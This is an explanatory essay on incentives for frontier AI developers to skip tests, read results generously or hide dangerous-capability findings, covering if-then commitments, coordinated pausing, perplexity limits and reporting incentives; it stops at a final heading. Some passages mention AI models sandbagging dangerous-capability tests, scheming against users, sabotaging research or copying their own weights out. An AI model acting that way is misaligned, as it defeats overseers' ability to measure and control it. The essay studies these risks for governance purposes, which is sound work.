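# Keeping AI developers reporting when disclosure of a dangerous capability triggers restrictions

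## How a finding about an AI model comes to restrict its developer

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability; Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. Before they release a model, and often while they are still training it, these companies test it for dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Several companies have published policies under which a worrying result restricts how they store the model, who may use it and, in some cases, whether they may continue training it. Researchers have proposed wider rules under which one company's result would also restrict its competitors, and in 2026 some of the companies' own leaders came to support the idea.

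All such rules depend on somebody finding the capability and telling others about it. Usually, the company that finds it is the one whose work the rule would then restrict.

### Evaluations and thresholds

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, describes the ideal evaluation for weapons, which is impossible to run. Testers would give a group of reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise some basic equipment, time, money and the AI model, and tell them to produce and release a particular weapon. The testers would then compare the group's success with that of a control group working without the model.

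Testers therefore use substitutes. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but involve a harmless pathogen, which is slow and expensive. They can have a human expert play the part of a future AI model over a chat channel, see which steps advice helps with most, and turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. The most common method in 2024, and the cheapest, was to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but a good score doesn't show that a model would make one, because answering questions is much easier than coaching a beginner through months of practical work. As models improve, fewer of them do badly on the cheap tests, so those tests can rule out the danger for fewer models.

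Somebody has to judge whether a test result understates or overstates what the model can do. A model may look harmless because the testers prompted it badly, gave it no tools or skipped further training that would have brought out the ability. Bringing out a model's full ability, known as elicitation, takes skilled people and time. A model may also look dangerous because it has memorised similar tasks from its training data.

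A threshold is the level of capability at which a rule or pledge requires some action. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, includes a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a suitably equipped model meets this threshold if it can find previously unknown security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it from step to step.

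In the summer of 2026 a model called Astra approached that threshold. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical capability and was pausing some work. Eleven days later, OpenAI still had only "preliminary evidence", according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, a news summary, reports that the company continued testing with public and private benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and expert assessments, and that Astra scored 100% on one benchmark for developing exploits. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. Two days later it released the model with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

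An unresolved result was enough to start the restriction in this case, and the restriction was short. It is less clear how much of the halt the test results caused, because OpenAI had also had a security incident during a model evaluation, involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) links the pause in some frontier training, including training related to Astra, to that incident. The public learned of each step from OpenAI's own announcements.

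At first, a new model exists only on its developer's computers, and the developer decides who else may examine it. Even an outsider with unusually good access needs the developer's consent to publish. METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent part of autumn 2026 assessing how far AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is plausible but would also apply to a great many findings. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible readings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the world cannot see what goes on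 inside AI companies and announces plans to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is the usual way to attach a consequence to a threshold. If a model has capability X, the developer must delay release or further training until safeguards Y are in place. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives the example of a model able to advise a malicious person so well that he would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, since anyone who has the weights can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do both should neither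 release the model nor keep it. In practice, this probably means stopping training when warning signs appear, before the model has the capability, so some companies set the trigger a little below the level they fear.

People who disagree about how dangerous AI will be can still agree on this format. Someone who expects dangerous models next year expects safeguards next year, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary expects little more than some testing. By 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published policies of roughly this form, and sixteen companies had said they would adopt something similar. OpenAI had also acted on its policy before Astra. According to its August 2026 notice about that model, it expanded testing and added security controls in June 2025, when its models neared the "High" threshold for biology.

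The pledges are looser than the formula, though. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of these policies, quotes a company that promises to delay or pause development "in the worst case" until it has mitigated or contained the danger. The reviewers asked what would count as sufficient mitigation and which explicit threshold would trigger the pause. The company also promises that if its models pass certain benchmark scores before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, it will halt development until the tests are ready. Under most if-then commitments, a developer that never tests never triggers a restriction, but under this one, failing to prepare the tests can itself halt development.

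It has also become harder to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote on its Responsible Scaling Policy web page that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Coordinated pausing

An if-then commitment binds the company that made it, and a rival with a similar model can carry on. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, set out a way to close that gap in 2023. The scheme of Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, has five steps:

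1. The developer, an outside organisation or both evaluate every frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back its release and does the same with similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already on the market and stops publishing related research, so that others cannot quickly reproduce the capability.
3. Other developers hear of the failure, whether from the finder, from a public announcement or through a third party, and stop the same kinds of work on their own similar models.
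4. During the pause the developer contains the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, ideally with a third party overseeing the work.
5. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, which might sit higher than the danger threshold that started the pause.

Alaga and Schuett do not settle where the danger threshold lies or how alike two models must be to count as similar. They acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet supports the benefits they expect. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but it is easy to agree with a pause in principle. Unlike an ordinary if-then commitment, the scheme also gives companies a motive to trigger a pause dishonestly. A company in the lead might do so to hold its rivals back, and one that has fallen behind might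 want time to catch up. Whoever runs such a scheme would therefore have to guard against false reports as well as failures to report.

The scheme comes in four versions, which divide the work differently.

| Version | Who tests | Who notifies other developers | Who enforces | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody in particular; results become public | Nobody; only public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
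| Pausing agreement (a contract among developers) | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor (one auditor for all) | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing (by law) | An outside auditor | A regulator, once the developer has notified it | The regulator, with fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

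Voluntary pausing depends almost entirely on the developer, which can run its tests in a way that keeps the model below the threshold and can decline to publish the results. Under a contract, outsiders do the testing, but a developer that finds a dangerous capability is still responsible for telling its competitors, and a signatory may prefer to break the contract and pay the penalty. A mutual auditor can report the finding without relying on the developer to do so, which is a large advantage for disclosure. But an auditor knows only the model it gets to test, and the version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested before its release in 2023 differed from the one OpenAI released. A legal requirement adds fines and powers of investigation, though the developer must still hire the auditor and notify the regulator.

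Alaga and Schuett want the law to eventually require pausing, and regard the mutual auditor as the best compromise between what is desirable and what might happen. They doubt developers would readily submit to it. A pause could cost a company millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, and the company would have to trust the auditor's judgement and trust its main competitors to take part.

Competition law is another obstacle to a joint pause. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without hearing any justification. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement of this kind. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies this law to the four versions of pausing. Voluntary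 pausing raises little concern because the companies have not agreed to anything, and obeying a legal requirement to pause would not break antitrust law. A pausing agreement carries a considerable risk. The risk of using a mutual auditor is somewhere in between, because one company's failed test would still limit another's output.

A safety motive may not protect AI labs that agree to pause from antitrust liability. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) notes that the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered public safety. It adds that the commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove to a court that competitors had struck an agreement.

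### Whom a finding binds at the end of 2026

A finding may restrict the finder alone, all developers of similar models, or all frontier developers. At the end of 2026, only restrictions on the finder alone exist, mainly as pledges. OpenAI's framework is the clearest working example. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and it now says only that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. In June 2026, Felstead saw no sign of an imminent federal statute that would make developers stop at a capability threshold. Some states have frontier AI safety laws, and the sponsors of three of them issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) in September, but a law such as California's SB 53 focuses on what developers publish and report. The bills in the US Senate are still drafts.

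The restriction Alaga and Schuett designed, which would apply to all developers of similar models, remains a proposal. OpenAI moved partway towards it on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a related plan from OpenAI's chief scientist, under which each company would adopt the same limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. One company's model reaching a limit would not stop another company's work. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. This matters for disclosure because developers routinely track loss during training, so none could claim not to have measured it, although Kaplan,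 Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that they rarely share such data.

Proposals to restrict all frontier developers have prominent backers but no legal force. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked for a mechanism to slow or stop development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. The company expected to pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that by September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rivals voiced support. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement on the subject, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination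 to pace automated research* points out that they requested tools for setting the pace and did not call for a pause.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would set conservative limits on development before any finding of danger, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. This would remove the developer's discretion over when a restriction begins, but it would also restrict much work that no test had shown to be dangerous. No government has adopted the treaty.

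For now, a restriction usually begins with a fact that one company knows and its competitors do not. OpenAI describes its own pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Wider rules would restrict rivals too, but they would still restrict the company that reported the finding. That leaves the question of why a company would report a finding that leads to restrictions on its own work.

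## Not testing, reading results generously, and staying silent

A developer that wants to avoid a restriction can skip testing for the dangerous capability, interpret the test results generously, or stay silent about what it concludes. A law that prevents one of these may do nothing to prevent the others.

Not testing means that the developer lacks evidence that a competent and timely test would have produced. The developer may have run no test, tested after the model was in use, chosen a test too crude to detect the capability, or put little effort into elicitation.

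A developer reads results generously when it decides that its model is below the threshold, although a competent reader with nothing at stake would say that the model had reached it or might have. The developer can do this by calling a fairly clear result inconclusive, or by moving the threshold once it sees that the model is likely to reach it.

A developer stays silent when it accepts that its model has reached the threshold but does not tell the authority or other body that should know. A late report counts as silence for the length of the delay. A partial report also counts if the missing part would change the reader's conclusion.

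The simplest legal remedy is a duty to report known findings, which works much better against silence than against the other two failures.

| Failure | What would reveal it | Does a duty to report known findings reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not testing | Dates and records of tests; a much higher score when somebody else tests the same model | No, because the developer has no finding to report |
| Generous reading | Raw results set beside criteria written before the test; records of internal disagreement | Partly: the developer holds the evidence but denies that it amounts to a finding |
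| Silence | Internal documents; testimony from staff; a gap between the date of the conclusion and the date of the report | Yes, if the duty sets a deadline and specifies what the report must contain |

### Not testing

In practice, an if-then commitment depends on what the developer notices about a model rather than on what the model can do. An early critic of these commitments raised this objection and added that tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. A duty to report known findings also depends on what the developer notices, and it may give the developer a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities.

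Many company policies have focused on testing before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that this can be too late. Before release, thieves can steal a model's weights, employees can misuse the model, and an AI agent working inside the company could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers. METR recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. By that standard, a developer that runs every promised test in the week before release, after months of internal use, has tested late.

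A developer can also test on time but test the wrong version of a model. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it. Testing that version shows how well the refusals work, but reveals little about what somebody could do with the model after getting round them.

Poor elicitation is the hardest kind of weak testing to recognise, because honest testers also miss capabilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It then exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Nothing suggests that the first testers wanted a low score.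 Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish the least a model can do but never the most, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out all of a model's capabilities.

A low score on a dangerous-capability test doesn't prove that the model is safe or that its developer acted in bad faith. To tell whether the developer tested poorly or honestly missed a danger, an investigator would have to compare its effort with what testers knew how to do at the time. Using better tools to prepare the model for customers than to look for dangers would count against the developer.

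A model might also score low because it recognises a test of its hacking ability and deliberately does badly. Developers can try to counter this by training the model further on examples of the task, but that works only where people can supply the examples, which they cannot do for a kind of attack no human has thought of. A developer deceived this way has not committed any of the three failures, unless it neglected a countermeasure it knew about.

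*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a rule that would address weak testing directly. A developer would have to publish and justify the assumptions behind its tests, including that it considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that the test tasks are a good substitute for the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if they were inadequate. Careless testing could then halt development just as an alarming result could. However, the paper concludes that even careful developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, so the rule could halt their work too.

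### Reading results generously

The best direct testimony about the temptation to read results generously comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of if-then safety policies and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He led the February 2026 rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment to pause. The day it came out, he published a long explanation that he said reflected his own views, not Anthropic's.

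Anthropic's old policy required stronger protections as models reached higher thresholds, the next of which concerned weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research. People generally understood the policy to mean that a model at those thresholds would need protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he thought the public would have gained little from it.

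In that situation, Karnofsky wrote, there seemed to be "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, and he felt similar pressure to declare that the company's safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he wished the company were not in that position. He also expected honest risk assessments to be easier to write once an alarming conclusion no longer had such severe consequences for the company.

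Karnofsky was well placed to know, and the admission does not flatter his employer. But it supports a change he had urged for about a year, so he had some reason to stress the harm the old policy was doing. He describes pressure but gives no example of a decision it changed. He also worked on the process himself, and an outsider would need the company's internal records to check his assurance that the decisions were reasonable.

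*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the same incentive: reaching a higher threshold would have led to very costly measures or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Williams and Freund present this as one of Anthropic's own justifications for the change, and they largely agree with its reasoning. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

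Williams and Freund also point out a temptation in the old policy's escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent protections. A company relying on such a clause would have a reason to argue that its model added little to the existing danger, even when it added a lot. This is a subtler kind of generous reading, because the developer admits the capability and disputes only its importance. Williams and Freund are less satisfied with the new policy. Anthropic now has less reason to write a falsely reassuring report, but it still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so outsiders are not much better able to detect such a report.

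The revision also shows how hard it is for outsiders to recognise a moved threshold. The nearer of the old policy's two thresholds for automating AI research was a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy has a single threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. That was previously Anthropic's working definition of the more distant threshold. In the same month as the change, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold in this area. Anthropic may have replaced a poor threshold with a better one, and it made the change publicly, but a company trying to escape a restriction could have done the same. Reasons written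 down before the relevant test results came in would help outsiders distinguish the two cases.

Even readers with no stake in the answer may disagree about a result. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, calls this the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that people can see as either animal. Suppose a rule bars a model from the internet once it schemes (secretly works against its users) to a certain degree. Supporters of regulation will say that a model has reached the threshold as soon as testers get it to scheme. Opponents will reply that the testers set up an artificial situation to make it do so. A developer can then choose whichever of these two defensible readings suits it, without having to distort anything.

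### When nobody can show that the risk is low or high

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which protect a model's weights against theft and make it harder for users to get help with chemical or biological weapons. According to Karnofsky, the company did this because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite extensive work that included a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, whose results it had yet to publish. Karnofsky concluded that it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for the company to prevent harm but late enough for the evidence to persuade everyone else. He calls the period between those two points a grey zone and expects Anthropic to spend a long time in it.

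A developer in the grey zone claims too much if it reports that its model is either below or above the threshold. "Inconclusive" would be true, but a company could write that after a serious trial or a feeble test, so an honest report would have to show which it was. It would list the tests and model versions used, and state which results would have reassured the company and which would have alarmed it. It would also estimate how likely the model is to be over the threshold, and describe the work that might settle the question. In the ASL-3 case, Anthropic would have had to say that it could not rule out a serious danger, had not demonstrated one, and was running a trial to learn more.

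A developer's incentive to finish testing depends on how the rule treats uncertainty. If restrictions begin when the developer can no longer rule out the danger, it gains nothing by leaving the question open, but some harmless models will face restrictions. If restrictions begin only when somebody has demonstrated the danger, an unfinished test postpones them, and the developer usually controls how quickly the test proceeds.

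Anthropic acted because it could not rule out the danger, as OpenAI did a year later when it paused some of its work on Astra. The consequences for Anthropic were bearable. Karnofsky describes strong protection against misuse as an ambitious target that proved achievable, whereas the goals for the next level were not close to achievable. Companies probably find it much easier to admit uncertainty when doing so leads to more work on safeguards than when it leads to a halt.

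### Replacing judgement with a number

The shared limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed on 22 November 2026 would leave less to the developer's judgement, because they rest partly on pretraining loss, which developers measure anyway. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, expresses this loss as perplexity. The model reads a passage and, before each token (a word or part of a word), assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the passage has N tokens, the loss is the average

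L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

and perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would take the form of a minimum perplexity.

Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, supported perplexity as the shared measure in their own call for limits on AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

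Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important one for disclosure is that developers could game it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, he argues that a company could, at almost no cost, adjust its training so that the loss gets worse but the model does not.

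*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by the AI forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), gives an extreme example of how a company could game a perplexity limit. A company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test passage would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this at once, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it splits text into tokens, or trained its model to predict several tokens at a time, because the company might have good technical reasons for doing so. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and try to bring out abilities that the company had obscured. Even so, Larsen and colleagues consider perplexity harder to game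 than a promise to write an acceptable safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), and on balance they support the proposal.

Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

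Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this gap for models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also held for the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Kaplan also expects such a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

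A perplexity limit would leave little room for reading results generously, so a dishonest developer would have to manipulate how it produced the number. But perplexity doesn't specifically measure ability with weapons or hacking, and Pachocki lists its distance from practical evaluations as one of its weaknesses. A developer could report its perplexity on time and still keep quiet about a dangerous capability. Kaplan would also track the fully trained model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions would fill some of the gaps, but they would require evaluations, which would bring back much of the judgement that a single number was meant to avoid.

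### Staying silent

Concealing a finding is riskier for a company than never looking for one, because some of its staff know about the finding. Their messages and meeting notes may show when the company reached its conclusion, and if the law set a deadline for reporting, any delay past it would be a breach.

Partial disclosure is harder to prove, because everything in the report may be true. A company might report that its model refused every request for help with a weapon, but leave out that it gave expert help before it was trained to refuse. Anthropic's new policy helps catch such omissions by having an independent reviewer assess whether redactions materially change a risk report's conclusions. This review happens only if the model is "highly capable", which Williams and Freund call a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. The company also shares the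 unredacted reports with its regular-clearance staff, who could notice a misleading omission.

Secrecy can have a legitimate purpose. METR accepts that openness sometimes conflicts with security, and compares disclosing a dangerous capability to disclosing a new software flaw, which researchers need not announce immediately. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen might well be useful to an attacker. That justifies keeping the details from the public, but it is a weak reason to keep them from a government body that can store them safely. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies give such bodies the detailed methods and results when security prevents full publication. A developer that promptly reports to such a body has not stayed silent, even if it tells the public nothing.

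Commercial secrecy is harder to classify. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence to avoid speeding up other developers. Faster competitors would be a safety concern, but they would also be bad for Anthropic's business.

### Evidence of concealment and of candour

The broadest evidence of weak testing and reporting comes from Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, who reviewed what developers had published about their models by early 2025. Google listed no dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 without its safeguards, although customers could trivially remove them by using a Google service to retrain the model on unrestricted data. Meta publicly reported its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in one sentence, saying it had not detected a meaningful benefit to malicious users. In Meta's cybersecurity tests, models supposedly without guardrails still refused some requests. DeepSeek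 published no safety evaluation of its V3 model.

Other companies did better. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models for weapons-related abilities, but did not say how often that version refused. It also reported no results for the versions with safeguards. OpenAI gave results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Outside testers mostly worked with the versions that had safeguards, possibly because they could not get access to the others.

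These gaps are a good reason to distrust the published reports, but they are poor evidence of concealment, because a company may test thoroughly and publish little. Bowen and colleagues did not find a company hiding a known danger. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

There is also evidence that companies disclose information even when doing so hurts them. Anthropic took on the burden of ASL-3 without proof that it was necessary, and OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to publish its perplexity figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but published them because shared safety measures were urgent. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's. OpenAI also says it lost ground to competitors when it paused training and testing.

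It is hard to know how much these disclosures harm developers. Leicht argues that frightening results are good publicity for a developer because they suggest that its models are powerful. The perplexity figures may also be good publicity, since Larsen and colleagues see a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so in OpenAI's graph, which investors would presumably welcome. Astra reached users two days after OpenAI announced that it had crossed the threshold. None of this shows that a company would report a finding that would stop its work for a year.

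Both kinds of evidence are also limited because successful concealment leaves no public trace. The public would see about the same number of candid announcements whether concealment was rare or common. Independent testers could learn something by retesting older models with thorough elicitation and comparing the scores with those the developers published. But elicitation improves with time, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo, so a higher score would prove only that the original test had missed something. To find out why, investigators would need the developer's records from the time.

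## What a developer gains and loses by reporting

Outsiders don't need a developer's internal records to work out when hiding a finding would save it money, or how large a penalty or reward would change that. The simplest case is a developer that cares only about its own costs. Real developers have other motives too, but the simple case shows how large a financial incentive those motives would have to outweigh.

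### When reporting pays

Suppose a developer's tests have put a model over the threshold. If the developer reports this, it bears the cost of the triggered restriction, C, which includes lost revenue, extra safeguards and ground lost to competitors. It may also receive some benefit for reporting, b. If it hides the finding, there is a chance d that the finding comes out anyway, perhaps because an employee talks or a customer stumbles on the capability. The developer then bears the restriction after all and pays a concealment penalty, F, on top. A developer guided by cost alone therefore reports if

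C − b ≤ d(C + F)

Suppose the restriction would cost the developer $2 billion, a hidden finding has a one in ten chance, d, of coming out, and reporting brings no benefit. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the real ones. With no penalty for concealment, hiding costs $200 million on average and reporting costs $2 billion. Reporting costs no more than hiding only if the penalty, F, is at least $18 billion, nine times the cost of the restriction. If d were one half, a penalty of $2 billion would be enough, and if d were nine in ten, about $222 million would be enough.

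A $1 million penalty would achieve almost nothing. At the original d of one in ten, reporting would pay only if the restriction cost less than about $111,000, an amount a frontier developer would hardly notice.

The usual remedies each change one of these quantities. Leniency for the first developer to report raises b, penalties for hiding a danger raise F, protection and bounties for whistleblowers raise d, and a milder restriction lowers C.

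The inequality comes from a model of confession in Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A person who has caused harm can confess and receive a fixed sanction, or keep quiet and risk a larger one. He confesses if the fixed sanction is no more than the larger one multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The authority does best to set the fixed sanction equal to that product. Everyone who has caused harm then confesses, the expected sanction for causing harm stays the same, and the authority need only investigate people who have not confessed. Kaplow and Shavell add that real discounts for confessing are often too small to have this effect.

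With d at one in ten and no concealment penalty, their rule would cut the cost of reporting from $2 billion to $200 million. But an authority can't reduce a triggered restriction as freely as a fine, because the restriction is meant to contain the danger. A developer excused from nine tenths of it might go on working with a dangerous model. The authority would instead have to offer a benefit worth $1.8 billion in some other form, such as money or immunity from other penalties, and that would be hard to provide.

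The inequality also assumes that a developer either has a finding or doesn't. A developer that interprets an ambiguous result in its own favor can argue, if the result comes out, that it never had a finding to hide. If that argument succeeds half the time, the penalty has to be $36 billion instead of $18 billion.

### When testing pays

A developer must test before it has a finding to report, and it will consider the consequences before deciding to test. Let q be the chance that the model is over the threshold, say 0.2. Let u be the chance that a dangerous capability comes to light if the developer has not tested for it, say 0.05. Let G be the penalty for not testing, which the developer incurs only if the capability comes to light. For now, we ignore the cost of the tests and their value to the developer for its own purposes.

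| What the developer does | Expected cost | With no penalties | With F = $18bn and G = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reports any finding | q(C − b) | $400m | $400m |
| Tests and hides any finding | qd(C + F) | $40m | $400m |
| Does not test | qu(C + G) | $20m | $20m |

With no penalties, the developer does best not to test. A developer that tests and hides the result loses twice as much, because tests leave records and witnesses that make the capability more likely to come out.

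The $18 billion penalty makes a developer that finds a dangerous capability willing to report it. But it also increases the extra cost of testing, compared with not testing, from $20 million to $380 million. A concealment penalty alone can therefore lead developers to avoid testing instead of hiding what they find. That may be worse for everyone, because a developer that secretly knows about a danger can at least guard the model more carefully.

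To make testing worthwhile too, the penalty G must reach $38 billion, because the developer has only a one in twenty chance of ever paying it. If testing by outsiders raised u to 0.9, a penalty of about $222 million would be enough. Neither amount depends on q, the chance that the model is dangerous, because the developer pays nothing on either path if the model is harmless, so q affects both paths equally.

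### Choosing a weak test

A duty to test may produce only weak tests. Suppose the $18 billion concealment penalty is in force and the developer runs a test that would catch a dangerous capability one time in ten. If the test catches something, the developer reports it. If the test finds nothing, the developer is just as unlikely to be found out as if it had not tested. Its expected cost is $58 million, compared with $400 million for a test that always works. The developer also escapes the penalty for not testing, unless the authority can tell that the test was weak.

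Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how likely tests are to catch a model that has crossed a threshold. They place danger on a single scale and give the tests a sensitivity at each point on it. If A is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level, the chance of noticing the crossing is

1 − e^(−A)

The chance is about 63% when A is 1 and about 10% when A is 0.1. A model that has only just crossed the threshold has an A close to zero, so even an honest developer will often notice late. This makes it hard to apply any penalty for weak testing. Bova and colleagues also argue that competition between developers can prevent good tests from being developed, or stop people from acting on the results.

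A developer can even benefit from a weak test whose results it reports in full. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate but must by law tell the judge everything the investigation finds. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can choose an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although only half of those are guilty.

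A developer would want a test that errs the other way, toward clearing dangerous models. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and an authority restricts any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If a test clears every safe model and 44% of the dangerous ones, a cleared model has just under a 10% chance of being dangerous. The authority therefore lets every cleared model through, even though the developer has hidden nothing.

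Detailed results would make this harder, but developers may prefer not to produce them. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) finds that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose how to test their own goods, and that a higher standard for passing can make the market better informed.

### Why silence does not give a developer away

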